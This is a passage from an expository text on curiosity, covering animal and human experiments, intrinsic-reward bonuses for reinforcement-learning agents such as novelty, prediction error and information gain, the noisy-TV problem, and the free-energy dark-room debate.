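A fair test would give every agent the same number of adjustable terms. Petrowski and Gašić could replace the belief in pain with a constant tuned by the search, or with a belief recorded during another agent's life. Replaying a recorded belief would keep the size and variability of the signal but disconnect it from what happens to the agent. If the original agents still did better on fresh simulations, the inference about pain would explain some of their advantage. Wang and Uchibe could run a similar check by coupling the robot's reward-seeking policy to a fixed random policy instead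 of the pain-avoiding one.

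## What curious agents are rewarded for, and why noise attracts them

In one of Singh and colleagues' experiments, agents practised opening boxes long before the boxes contained any food. Rhesus monkeys did something similar in 1950, when the psychologist Harry Harlow gave them a mechanical puzzle with six catches, clasps and levers that opened only in the right order. The monkeys earned no food for opening it, but they kept working until they made few mistakes. Harlow reported that their learning curve looked just like that of a hungry or thirsty animal working for a reward.

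Nagel (2023), in *Knowledge and surprise*, describes other experiments that separate curiosity from hunger. Rats that have gone a day without food will explore fresh bedding before they eat, and rats that are neither hungry nor thirsty will cross an electrified floor to reach a new area. Octopuses touch clams more often when hungry, but they explore plastic toys just as eagerly when full.

People also accept pain to settle trivial questions. Christopher Hsee and Bowen Ruan left volunteers in a room with some trick pens. A red sticker meant a pen would give a shock, a green one meant it was harmless, and a yellow one meant it could be either. The volunteers clicked more yellow pens than red and green ones together. A yellow pen is unpredictable, but one click reveals which kind it is, so the volunteers may have wanted either surprise or knowledge. A designer has to choose which to reward,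 because only an agent rewarded for surprise would keep tossing a fair coin.

### Novelty, gaps and the middle of the scale

The psychologist Daniel Berlyne drew two distinctions in 1960 that researchers still use, as Wu recounts in *Computational Curiosity* (2015). *Perceptual curiosity* is a response of the senses to something new, and it fades with exposure. *Epistemic curiosity* is an appetite for knowledge, which Berlyne thought was distinctively human. He also distinguished *specific curiosity*, such as looking up the name of an actor, from *diversive curiosity*, such as flicking through channels to relieve boredom.

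Berlyne also considered a stimulus more novel if the animal had met it less often or less recently, or if it was less similar to stimuli the animal had met before. He expected exploration to peak at an intermediate level of novelty, because too little stimulation leads to boredom and too much leads to withdrawal.

George Loewenstein's 1994 *information-gap* theory also predicts a peak, but for a different reason. In his theory, curiosity arises when people notice a gap between what they know and what they want to know, which they can't do without some knowledge. People usually report the most curiosity about trivia questions when they are about half sure of the answer. Infants likewise attend most to moderately unpredictable sequences, and Oudeyer cites a study in which 17-month-olds attended more to learnable patterns in an artificial language than to unlearnable ones.

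Dubey and Griffiths (2017), in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, tried to explain why curiosity sometimes favours the new and sometimes the half-known. In their model, a person who has met item *k* a total of *h* times knows the right response to it with a probability of 1 − *e*⁻ʰ. The item will come up again with a probability of *p*, so knowing it is worth *p* times the chance of responding correctly. Curiosity is the increase in that worth from a little more exposure:

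$$\Omega_k=p_k\,e^{-h_k}$$

If every item is equally likely to return, *p* is a constant and curiosity is highest for items the person has never met. If familiar items are likelier to return, *p* grows with *h*, and the peak moves to the middle. The table leaves out a constant factor in each case:

| Earlier exposures | Confidence | Curiosity if all items are equally likely to return | Curiosity if familiar items are likelier to return |
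|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.07 |

Dubey and Griffiths tested this online with 298 people, who rated 40 trivia questions and could then see any answer by waiting ten seconds. The participants then took a quiz on ten of the questions and earned 8 cents for each correct answer. One group knew that the quiz would favour questions they were confident about, and the other knew that it would draw questions at random. The researchers report that the results confirmed their predictions.

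The experiment is better evidence about sensible studying than about curiosity, because participants could earn money from the answers they revealed. The match with Loewenstein is also looser than the researchers suggest, since the formula they attribute to him peaks at a confidence of 0.37 and theirs peaks at 0.63. Still, the model is useful to designers because it shows that one aim can produce either an inverted U or a simple preference for novelty, depending on the surroundings.

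### Five ways to reward curiosity

Engineers usually add a curiosity bonus to the reward for the task, with a weight η that the designer chooses:

$$r=r^{\text{ext}}+\eta\,r^{\text{int}}$$

The simplest bonus uses visit counts. Xu, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty is not surprise*, define the novelty of a state as

$$N(s)=-\log_2\frac{C_s+1}{t+n}$$

where *C*ₛ is the number of visits to the state so far, *t* the number of steps and *n* the number of states. In a world of 11 states, after 89 steps, a state with 24 visits has a novelty of 2 bits and a state with none has 6.64 bits. This captures only the first of Berlyne's three criteria. It also fails for a robot with a camera, which never receives exactly the same image twice, so that every image counts as new. Meng and Cui (2026), in *Curiosity-Driven Exploration with Information Bottleneck Representations and Matrix-Based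 Mutual Information*, use a common remedy. They compress each image to a few numbers and measure how many earlier experiences lie close by, which brings back Berlyne's criterion of similarity.

A second bonus pays for prediction error. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this in 1991, and Deepak Pathak and colleagues applied it to video games in 2017 with their *Intrinsic Curiosity Module*. The agent learns to predict the next state *s′* from its current state and action, and its bonus is the squared distance between the prediction and what happened:

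$$r^{\text{int}}=\lVert\hat{s}'-s'\rVert^2$$

Pathak's agent predicts a compressed description of the next image instead of the image. To build that description, a second network learns to guess the agent's action from the images before and after it. Details that don't help identify the action, such as drifting clouds, tend to drop out of the description, so the agent earns little reward for failing to predict them.

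*Random network distillation*, which Yuri Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses a prediction error to measure something closer to novelty. One neural network has random weights that never change. A second network learns to copy its output *f*(*s′*) on the images the agent meets, and the bonus is the copying error:

$$r^{\text{int}}=\lVert\hat{f}(s')-f(s')\rVert^2$$

After training on many images of a kitchen, the second network copies the first accurately in the kitchen but poorly in a garden, so the agent gets more reward in the garden. The correct output depends only on the current image, so the error can fall even when the agent's previous action and the next image are unpredictable.

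Another group of designs rewards *learning progress*, the fall in prediction error over recent practice:

$$r^{\text{int}}=e_{\text{earlier}}-e_{\text{now}}$$

Schmidhuber also proposed rewarding an agent for reducing its error in the early 1990s, and Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan developed the idea for robots. Suppose a robot's error has stayed at 0.90 on one activity and at 0.05 on a second, but has fallen from 0.80 to 0.50 on a third and from 0.70 to 0.60 on a fourth. The first activity is too hard and the second too easy, so neither earns a reward. The robot practises the third until its error levels out, then turns to the fourth.

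In the Playground Experiment, which Oudeyer describes, a four-legged robot with this reward sat on a baby's play mat. It had a toy elephant to bite, a hanging toy to hit with its leg, and a second robot that imitated its sounds. It began with disorganised movements, moved on to trying its basic actions one at a time, and then discovered what it could do with the objects and that the other robot responded to it. That order came from what the robot could learn at each point and was not programmed. Rewarding learning progress thus gives an agent something like the preference for moderate difficulty that Berlyne and Loewenstein described.

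The last of the five bonuses is information gain, which measures how much an observation changes an agent's beliefs. Calculating this exactly is practical only in small environments. In larger ones, VIME estimates how much each observation changes a neural network's beliefs about the environment. Another method, which needs less computation, trains several networks on the same experience and rewards the agent where their predictions differ, on the assumption that the predictions will converge with enough data.

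Meng and Cui observe that most of these bonuses produce something like diversive curiosity, sending an agent towards whatever is rare or hard to predict. Researchers are still working on how to give an agent a specific question to answer.

### After Montezuma's Revenge

The early deep-learning work concentrated on video games with rare rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a labyrinth of 99 rooms, and the first reward is a key that lies beyond ladders, ropes and a skull. Nagel cites an estimate that random play reaches the key once in 500,000 attempts. An agent with no other source of reward therefore has almost nothing to learn from, like the agents that never found the end of the invisible path. Agents with curiosity bonuses progressed rapidly on the game in 2018, and for some years it was the usual test for new bonuses.

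Later designs mostly combined the earlier bonuses or changed how they represented states. Never Give Up rewards states that are new in the current episode or new in the agent's whole life. The lifelong reward fades as the world becomes familiar, but the episodic reward resets each episode, so the agent keeps exploring throughout training. Agent57, which did well across Atari games, uses this method to explore. RE3 compresses each image with a fixed random network and rewards images with few close neighbours. Other researchers have since applied such bonuses beyond games, to text written by language models.

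No bonus has proved best on every task. Meng and Cui's design combines a bonus for rarity with one for prediction error. It explored much more efficiently than the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and random network distillation on Acrobot, where an agent has to swing up a jointed pendulum, but it was not consistently better on MountainCar, another standard test with a simpler state.

### The noisy television

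Schmidhuber described an agent that encounters a screen of white noise. The screen carries much information in the technical sense, since nobody can compress it or predict the next dot, but it contains no pattern to learn. An agent rewarded for unpredictability may watch it indefinitely, which is known as the *noisy-TV problem*. In a version by Burda and colleagues, the agent could also change the channel, so its own actions produced the randomness.

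A small example shows which bonuses are vulnerable. Suppose a button turns on a light that is red or green at random, and an agent estimates the chance of each colour from its experience. Suppose also that the two colours have come up equally often before each of these presses:

| Bonus | 1st press | 11th press | 101st press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared prediction error | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Surprisal, in bits | 1 | 1 | 1 |
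| Information gain, in bits | 0.19 | 0.005 | 0.00007 |

The first two bonuses never fall, because even a perfect model of the light cannot predict its colour. Information gain soon becomes negligible. Learning progress is zero on average, since the average error stays the same. It would also be zero in a dark room once the agent had learned that the room stays dark. In practice, an agent has to estimate its progress from a few attempts, and random errors can seem to fall by chance, so it may occasionally return to the noise.

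Sources disagree about the effect of rewarding novelty. Meng and Cui write that a bonus for rarity prevents an agent from getting stuck, because a state loses its appeal as it becomes familiar, even if it remains unpredictable. In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025), Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues group novelty with surprise as signals that keep drawing agents to randomness.

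Both can be right, depending on how many states the randomness produces. A light with two colours adds only two states, which soon become familiar, while a television that never repeats a picture is always novel. The same applies to random network distillation, except that its second network may eventually learn to copy the first on any picture of the same general kind.

An agent that seeks rare states tends to spread its visits evenly, so the time it spends in a random region is roughly proportional to the number of states there. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated worlds of 100 states, 16 of them in a random room. Agents with a novelty bonus soon visited all states about equally often, which puts them in the random room about 16% of the time. Agents with a surprise bonus ended up spending much of their time there. If the random room had held 86 of the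 100 states, the novelty seekers would also have spent most of their time in it.

A bonus that never fades also keeps competing with the task reward. Suppose an agent with a discount factor γ of 0.9 can earn +5 by reaching a goal on its fifth step, or stay in front of a screen that gives a bonus of 0.5 at every step. The goal is worth 0.9⁴ × 5, or about 3.28, and the screen is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.9) = 5, so the agent stays. If the bonus were 0.1, the screen would be worth only 1, and the agent would go to the goal. The designer can lower the bonus's weight, η, during training, but has to guess when the agent has explored enough. Never Give Up learns several policies side by side, each with its own fixed η, including one with an η of zero that learns only from the task reward.

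### Fifty random pictures

Researchers long assumed that people are not drawn to noise, since few of us watch static for long. Modirshanechi and colleagues tested this with a task in which people could visit a source of randomness as often as they liked. They recruited 63 people through advertisements on a Swiss university's website and analysed the choices of 57.

Each participant saw a picture on a screen with three disks below it, and clicking a disk brought up another picture. Each picture represented one of 61 states. Six states formed a path towards the goals, two were traps that sent the person back to the start of the path, and three were goals. The other 50 made up a random part of the environment. At the fourth state on the path, one disk led to one of these 50 states, chosen by chance. From there, one disk always led back to the path and the other two led to another random state.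 The experimenters made sure that everyone entered the random part at least once by assigning the random move to whichever disk the person clicked first at the fourth state.

Participants had to reach a goal five times. They knew that there were three goals, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not how the pictures were connected. In fact the path led to the same goal practically every time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in 100 million. The experimenters chose the value of that goal at random for each person, which produced three groups:

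| Value of the goal they found | People analysed | Better goals still to find |
|---|---|---|
| 2 francs | 21 | Two |
| 3 francs | 19 | One |
| 4 francs | 17 | None |

Before anyone had found a goal, participants learned to avoid the traps and spent more of their time in the random part. After the first success, the people with the least valuable goal searched longest and spent the largest share of their steps among the random pictures. Their search was about as long in the fifth round as in the second, although the evidence that it did not decline is moderate, with odds of 3.7 to 1. Some people who had already found the 4-franc goal also kept returning to the random pictures, even though they had nothing more to gain.

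Bad memory does not explain this. At the end, participants drew a map of the connections between pictures, and 30 of the 57 reconstructed the whole path. About 28% connected the fourth state with the one random picture on the sheet. Half of them had never made that move, so they had apparently understood that the fourth state led to a set of pictures.

Modirshanechi and colleagues conclude that people explored the random part too much, which is debatable for the 2-franc group. These people knew that better goals existed, and once they had learned the eight other states, only the random part still had pictures they hadn't seen. Seeing all 50 would take more than 200 random draws on average, and nobody had told them there were 50. The 4-franc group is better evidence that people explored too much, and the analysis may understate the excess. The researchers excluded six people, four of them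 for taking more than three times their group's average number of actions. Three of those four were in the 4-franc group. The researchers took this as inattention, but it could also have been heavy exploration.

### Which signal fits the choices best

To find out what drew people to the random pictures, Modirshanechi and colleagues compared four learning algorithms. Each algorithm learned one set of values for money, and three of them also learned a second set for an intrinsic reward. An action's probability depended on a weighted sum of the two:

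$$\pi(a\mid s)\;\propto\;\exp\big[\beta_{\text{ext}}Q_{\text{ext}}(s,a)+\beta_{\text{int}}Q_{\text{int}}(s,a)\big]$$

The intrinsic reward was novelty in one algorithm, surprisal in another and information gain in a third. The fourth had no intrinsic reward and explored only because its values started high, like the delivery robot that tried every route. The researchers let the weights differ between the three groups, so any of the algorithms could explain why people with a poor goal explored more.

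They fitted each algorithm to the choices of two thirds of the participants and tested it on the rest. The novelty algorithm predicted the choices best, both overall and within each group, and information gain came second. In simulations of the fitted algorithms, the novelty agents also came closest to people on 43 measures of behaviour, such as the share of steps spent among the random pictures. Agents driven by the other two intrinsic rewards reproduced several of the same patterns less accurately.

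The poorer fit of information gain makes sense, because an agent that seeks it loses interest in the 50 pictures once it has learned that they appear at random, while the 2-franc group kept going back. Surprisal also predicts lasting attraction, so the conclusion that novelty fits better than surprisal depends on the detailed fit.

The fit was good but far from complete. The novelty algorithm correctly predicted just over 40% of actions in the first round and more than 60% in the fifth, compared with 33% by chance. It has 27 adjustable parameters, and Modirshanechi and colleagues say it summarises thousands of choices but may not match how people made them. They did not register their analysis in advance. They expect the result for information gain to hold for learning progress too, but did not fit an algorithm that seeks it.

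Their random pictures also differ from static because every click could bring a distinct new image, which they compare to endless scrolling on social media. People may resist static and still be drawn in by a stream of varied pictures.

### Novelty without surprise

An earlier experiment from the same laboratory supports the distinction between novelty and surprise. Novelty depends on how often a state has come up, and surprise on how likely it seemed after the previous state and action. Xu and colleagues give the example of a refrigerator that your flatmate has sent away for repair. Its absence from the kitchen is novel either way, but it is surprising only if you didn't know it was going.

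In one experiment, 12 people searched for a goal among 10 other states. Each state offered four actions, and each action always led to the same next state. Choosing at random would have taken about 10,000 steps to reach the goal, but the participants needed 118 on average the first time and fewer than 20 in later rounds. They kept falling into traps near the start, so they visited the states close to the goal least often. A preference for rarely visited states therefore led them towards the goal, even though they did not know where it was.

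After five rounds, the experimenters swapped two of the states without warning. Participants took 68 steps on average to find the goal again, and they kept using what they had learned about the unchanged states. The algorithm that best explained their choices sought novelty but not surprise. It used surprise to raise its learning rate, so it revised its values faster after an unexpected move.

Engineers can also use surprise to raise an agent's learning rate, which speeds up learning without giving the agent a reason to look for more surprises. The kitchen robot had a fixed learning rate of 0.1 and needed two burns to learn to go round the hot plate. If the unexpected contact had raised the rate to 0.5, the first burn would have lowered the value of reaching across from 2 to −2.65, and the robot would have gone round from then on.

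The sample of twelve people was small, and the layout favoured novelty because people could reach rare states only by making progress. The finding is considerably stronger because novelty also fitted best in the later experiment, which had more people and many rare states that led nowhere.

### Likeness and usefulness

A model can describe people accurately because it reproduces their mistakes, so these results are not by themselves a reason to build agents that seek novelty. Modirshanechi and colleagues' best model spends time among the random pictures because the participants did. A designer who wants an agent to collect 4 francs as quickly as possible should prefer one that stops going there.

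Gruaz and colleagues measured usefulness separately, without any human data. They simulated agents with six different intrinsic rewards in 135 classes of environment and scored them on three aims. They then checked each aim against a practical task, in which the agent had to find or reach an ordinary reward:

| Aim | Best single bonus | Practical task with the same winner |
|---|---|---|
| Discover every state quickly | Information gain | Find a reward that is there from the start |
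| Learn an accurate model | Information gain | Reach a reward whose location is announced late |
| Keep visiting all states evenly | Novelty | Find a reward that appears late without notice |

These are averages, and the layout could reverse them. Novelty seekers discovered new states fastest where many actions led back into the same room, because the other agents kept testing those actions. They were among the slowest in a maze with many branches, because they followed one branch to its end and missed the parallel ones. An agent whose bonus weighted novelty and information gain equally came close to the best score on all three aims. This mixture looks like a sensible first choice for a small, unfamiliar environment. It is a less certain choice for a robot with a camera, because the simulated agents had perfect memories and could calculate both quantities exactly.

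Some products should be judged by how closely they resemble people. Wu wanted to build a virtual classmate whose curiosity would make an educational game more believable, and a classmate that lost interest in every distraction after the optimal number of looks would not be convincing. Similarly, a researcher predicting how long people will scroll through a feed needs a model that keeps scrolling as people do.

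No single formula explains human curiosity in every experiment. Gruaz and colleagues list experiments in which novelty, surprise, information gain, learning progress or the number of available options best explained what people did. They suggest that the explanation varies because the best strategy depends on the task. Dubey and Griffiths' model similarly switches between new and half-known items depending on the task. In Modirshanechi and colleagues' task, only unseen pictures could have been better goals, and Dubey and Griffiths' model also favours novelty in that kind of setting.

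Returning to the random part might be useful in other settings, though it looks like a mistake in this experiment, where that part never contained a goal. If the experimenters had moved the 4-franc goal there before the last round without telling anyone, the people who kept going back would have had the best chance of finding it, and an agent that sought only information gain might already have stopped visiting.

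## Whether curiosity lowers or raises entropy

The people who kept going back to the fifty random pictures raised the entropy of the states they visited, whereas an agent that seeks information gain lowers the entropy of its beliefs. Both are curious in an ordinary sense. Designers have built agents around at least four different entropies, two of which they lower and two of which they raise:

| Entropy of | Effect | Method |
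|---|---|---|
| The agent's beliefs | Lowers | Information-gain exploration |
| Its observations | Lowers | SMiRL, or surprise minimising reinforcement learning |
| The states it visits | Raises | State-coverage methods such as RE3 |
| Its actions | Raises | Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, such as soft actor-critic |

If an agent can observe its whole state, the entropy of its observations is the same as the entropy of its states, which SMiRL trains the agent to lower and RE3 trains it to raise.

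### A dark room and two coins

Suppose an agent can visit three places. The first is a dark room where nothing happens. In the second, someone tosses a coin that the agent knows to be fair. In the third, the coin always lands the same way, but the agent doesn't know which way and thinks heads and tails equally likely. The agent's *predictive entropy* is its uncertainty about what it will see next. All figures are in bits:

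| Place | Predictive entropy, first look | Expected information gain, first look | Predictive entropy, later looks | Expected information gain, later looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Fixed coin | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Before the first toss, the two coins are equally unpredictable. Only the fixed coin can teach the agent anything, and one toss teaches it everything. Agents with different aims therefore part ways quickly:

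| Aim | Goes first to | Stays at |
|---|---|---|
| High information gain | Fixed coin | No particular place |
| High surprisal | Either coin | Fair coin |
| Low surprisal | Dark room | Dark room |
| Even coverage of places | Any place | None, visits all three equally |
| High action entropy | Any place | None, picks at random |

An agent that avoids surprisal would stay at the fixed coin just as readily if it had started there and seen one toss. The state-coverage agent's behaviour depends on what counts as a state. If each face of each coin is a separate state, the agent can reach four states (darkness, two faces of the fair coin and one of the fixed coin), and it must spend half its time at the fair coin to cover them evenly.

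The last two agents behave alike here only because each place has one door. If two of four doors led to the dark room, an agent with maximum action entropy would open each door a quarter of the time and make half its visits to the dark room. A state-coverage agent would open each of those two doors only a sixth of the time.

Soft actor-critic, the best-known maximum-entropy method, adds the entropy of the policy to the reward with a weight α. If two actions have values of 1 and 0, the agent chooses the better one 73% of the time when α is 1 and almost always when α is 0.1. This keeps it trying alternatives, but it has no preference for actions that would teach it something. (Lowering the entropy of a language model's answers reverses the sign of this term.)

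### Why an information seeker looks for surprises

The expected information gain in the table follows from a short derivation. Let *h* be a hypothesis, such as "this coin always lands heads", and *o* an outcome. The expected gain is the average distance between the beliefs after the outcome and the beliefs before it:

$$\text{expected gain}=\sum_{h,o}p(h,o)\log_2\frac{p(h\mid o)}{p(h)}$$

By Bayes' rule, *p*(*h* | *o*)/*p*(*h*) equals *p*(*o* | *h*)/*p*(*o*). Substituting this and splitting the logarithm gives

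$$\text{expected gain}=H(O)-\sum_h p(h)\,H(O\mid h)$$

The first term is the predictive entropy. The second is the average entropy that would remain if the agent knew which hypothesis was true. For the fair coin the difference is 1 − 1 = 0, and for the fixed coin it is 1 − 0 = 1. For the coin that was either fair or two-headed, the predictive entropy is 0.81 bits and the remaining entropy averages 0.5 bits, so the difference is 0.31 bits, as found earlier.

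An agent that wants to lower the entropy of its beliefs should therefore look for observations with high entropy, provided the uncertainty comes from its own ignorance. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) uses the same identity to connect several theories of motivation.

The word "surprise" can refer to either side of this distinction. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) identifies 18 mathematical definitions. In its example, someone expects a warm day, opens the curtains and sees snow. The surprise might lie in the failed prediction or in having to trust the weather forecast less. *Novelty or Surprise?* (Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre, 2013) discusses the second kind as *Bayesian surprise*, which is information gain.

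An approximation can turn one kind of surprise into the other. *Surprise-Based Intrinsic Motivation for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines surprise as the distance between the true probabilities of the next state and those in the agent's model. This distance is zero for a coin that the agent knows is fair. But an agent doesn't know the true probabilities, so the paper substitutes surprisal, whose average equals the distance plus the entropy of the true probabilities. For the fair coin, that average is 1 bit, so the agent is again drawn to noise. Surprisal still performed well on several hard exploration tasks, perhaps because those simulations contained little randomness.

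### Where avoiding surprise produces skill

An agent that avoids surprisal looks useless in the three-place example, but it can do well in a world that won't leave it alone. Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, began from the observation that living things struggle to keep an orderly niche against disruption. Their agent alternates between two steps. It fits a model of how probable each state is, given what it has seen, and it adjusts its policy to reach states that the model considers probable:

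$$r=\log p(s)$$

With simple visit counts as the model, this is Xu and colleagues' novelty bonus with the sign reversed.

Berseth and colleagues' agents played Tetris and Doom successfully, kept a simulated humanoid from falling and escaped enemies in a maze, all without any reward for the task. Tetris shows why this can work. Pieces keep arriving, so if the agent clears no lines, the stack grows into arrangements the agent has never seen. Clearing lines brings back a nearly empty board, which is familiar. An agent that cannot pause the game therefore has to play well to keep its surroundings predictable.

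The same reward can make a system steadier when it is only part of the objective. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) adds it to the main reward in an energy-control simulation, with a weight of 0.12. Energy use was more consistent than with the standard algorithm alone, and measured entropy was lower throughout training. The lower entropy is expected because the agent was rewarded for it, but an operator might want steady energy use anyway.

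In a quiet world, a designer would choose the opposite sign. *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an agent that learns whether to minimise or maximise surprise. It uses a multi-armed bandit, a simple algorithm that chooses among options by trial and error. The bandit favours whichever aim moves the agent's surprise further from the level that random actions would produce.

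Suppose random play in a busy game gives 4 bits of surprise, and the agent can lower this to 1 or raise it to 4.5. The bandit should choose minimising. In a quiet maze, random movement might give 2 bits, which the agent can lower to 1 or raise to 5, so the bandit should choose maximising. However, this criterion measures how much the agent can influence its surprise, not how much it can learn. An agent that could switch a noisy television on and off would have great influence over its surprise but nothing to learn from the screen.

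### The dark-room objection

The neuroscientist Karl Friston extended the avoidance of surprise to all living things in his *free energy principle*. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel (2009), in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?*, give an early version of the argument. With the critics' conclusion added, it runs as follows:

1. An organism can survive only in a limited range of states. A fish has to stay in water.
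2. The states of a surviving organism therefore have low entropy over time.
3. Entropy is average surprisal, so the organism must minimise its average surprisal.
4. It can do this by acting so that its senses receive what it expects.
5. A dark, silent, unchanging room offers almost no sensory surprisal.
6. The organism should therefore find such a room and stay there.

Most animals don't stay in a dark room, so some step in the argument must be wrong. The third step is doubtful because it moves from keeping entropy low to minimising it. An animal can keep its entropy low and still wander widely within a safe range, as a fish does in water. Only a demand for the lowest possible entropy implies that it should stay in the dark room.

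The name "free energy" comes from a further detail. An organism can't calculate surprisal directly, because it would have to consider every possible cause of what it senses. Friston proposes that it lowers a related quantity instead:

$$F=-\log_2 p(o)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(h)\,\|\,p(h\mid o)\big]$$

Here *q* is the organism's current belief about the causes, and the second term measures how far that belief is from the correct one. This distance can't be negative, so free energy is never less than surprisal. Suppose the coin that is either fair or two-headed lands heads, which has a surprisal of 0.42 bits. An agent that still thinks the two kinds of coin are equally likely has a free energy of 0.50 bits. If it raises the probability of the two-headed coin to two thirds, its free energy falls to 0.42 bits. Updating its beliefs can't lower this further, but the agent can keep later surprisal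 down by acting to change what it observes, so the dark room still looks attractive.

Friston's answer has changed over the years. In 2009, Friston and colleagues conceded that in one sense the objection was "absolutely right" and called it a nice description of going to bed. They added that nobody can stay there, because thirst or low blood sugar eventually brings surprises. This explains why animals leave a dark room to find water, but not why rats with free food in their home cage leave to explore a maze.

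The later and more influential answer is that surprise is relative to a model. Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), in *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization*, distinguish the entropy of an agent's states from their entropy given the agent's own model. Most people's models give a very low probability to being shut in the dark. If a model gives darkness a probability of 1%, darkness has a surprisal of 6.64 bits, however predictable the room is from one second to the next.

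Critics have continued to raise the objection. Thornton, Friston and Clark presented the dispute in 2012 as a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher. Zekun Sun and Chaz Firestone took it up again in 2020. Seth (2020) replied, as did Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark in *Controlled optimism* (2020). In *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2026), a review of a textbook that Friston co-wrote, Lundh quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith making the objection again in 2024. Lundh thinks the objection is misdirected, and cites Friston's observation that some animals have evolved to live in caves. These animals stay in the dark because their models make it unsurprising.

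### Curiosity as a prior belief

The cave dwellers show both the strength and the weakness of this reply. It can explain why some animals leave the dark and others stay, but it could also have explained people staying. The explanation depends on the *prior*, the belief an agent holds before it observes anything.

Schwartenbeck and colleagues are open about the connection with reward. In their account, unsurprising states are the ones that a conventional theory would call rewarding. The translation is easy to carry out. If a walk outside has a reward of 3 and the dark room 0, give each a probability proportional to 2 raised to its reward:

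| Option | Reward | Probability | Surprisal in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk outside | 3 | 8/9 | 0.17 |
| Dark room | 0 | 1/9 | 3.17 |

The two outcomes differ by 3 in both surprisal and reward, so an agent choosing between them makes the same choice under either description. A designer can match surprisal to reward in this way for any finite list of outcomes and rewards. Saying that people leave the dark because their prior favours variety restates their curiosity without explaining it.

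A 2009 simulation by Friston and colleagues illustrates this. In its environment, everything settles to rest unless the agent acts. The agent instead kept moving along a looping, chaotic path called a Lorenz attractor, and it returned to the path when an outside force pushed it away. The simulation shows that a strong expectation can drive behaviour without an explicit reward. But the agent kept moving only because the researchers had given it a model in which it was already moving along that path.

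Treating a preference as a belief also fits poorly with the ordinary idea of belief. A prisoner who has spent ten years in a dark cell has good reason to expect darkness tomorrow, but may still badly want to leave. Schwartenbeck and colleagues can handle this case because, in their model, the beliefs that represent goals do not change with the evidence. The agent then needs a second set of beliefs that does change, to predict what will happen. In *Some free-energy puzzles resolved* (2010), Friston uses priors in the more familiar way, to settle what an ambiguous sensation means.

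Lundh is generally sympathetic but doubts that a bacterium's needs are beliefs about what is likely, and argues that what ought to happen can't be reduced to what does happen. An engineer can use either description, but to explain animal behaviour, the reply needs independent evidence of what the animals' priors contain. The habitat in which a species evolved can provide some, so the cave example is stronger than a prior inferred only from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

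### A preference term and an information term

Friston has another reply that does more to explain curiosity. Lundh quotes him as saying that the first thing we would do in a dark room is turn on the light, because this resolves uncertainty. Here the agent acts for the sake of information, whatever it prefers to see. *Active inference*, the theory of action based on the free energy principle, expresses this through *expected free energy*, which the agent tries to keep low:

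$$G=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 P(o)\big]}_{\text{preference}}-\underbrace{\text{expected information gain}}_{\text{information}}$$

*P*(*o*) is the preferred distribution of outcomes. An action scores well if it leads to preferred outcomes or teaches the agent something. The dark room and the two coins show how the terms interact. Suppose an agent may prefer darkness to coins by various degrees:

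| Preferred probability of darkness, heads and tails | Dark room | Fair coin | Fixed coin, first toss | Fixed coin, later tosses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 1.32 | 1.74 | 0.74 | 1.74 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.74 | 2.32 | 1.32 | 2.32 |

An agent with no preference for darkness tosses the fixed coin and is then indifferent to where it goes next. With a slight preference for darkness, it tosses the fixed coin once, then goes to the dark room and stays there. With a stronger preference, it never looks at the coin.

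The information term therefore explains why an agent would visit the coin without assuming that it likes coins. It doesn't explain why the agent would stay out of the dark once there is nothing left to learn, so the theory still needs the preference term for that. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) credits expected free energy with solving the dark-room problem, but its explanation also relies on the preference term: a human doesn't expect to be in a dark room for long, although a bat might.

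Kiefer explains that the information term appears because expected free energy uses the beliefs an agent holds about a future state before an observation, whereas ordinary free energy uses the beliefs it holds afterwards. When interpreting what it sees, the agent tries to change its beliefs as little as the evidence allows, but when choosing what to do, it looks for evidence that will change them a lot. The drive to explore depends on this reversal and does not follow simply from disliking surprise.

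The exact entropy term matters. In an earlier formula, from 2013, Schwartenbeck and colleagues valued a policy by the entropy of its outcomes plus their expected utility. They used this to explain why we like variety in chocolate bars more than in cars, since one chocolate bar is worth about as much as another. But outcome entropy rewards randomness as well as information. If the agent preferred all outcomes equally, the fair coin would be worth 1 bit more than the dark room at every toss, and the agent would stay with the coin forever.

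Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020), in *Sophisticated Inference*, write expected free energy in a form that includes the missing correction:

$$G=\underbrace{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[Q(o)\,\|\,P(o)\big]}_{\text{risk}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(o\mid s)\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

*Risk* is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers. *Ambiguity* is the randomness in the outcomes that would remain even if the agent knew the hidden state *s*. In the first row of the table, both coins have a risk of 0.58 before the first toss, but the fair coin also has an ambiguity of 1 bit. The 2013 formula counted only risk, so it gave both coins the same value.

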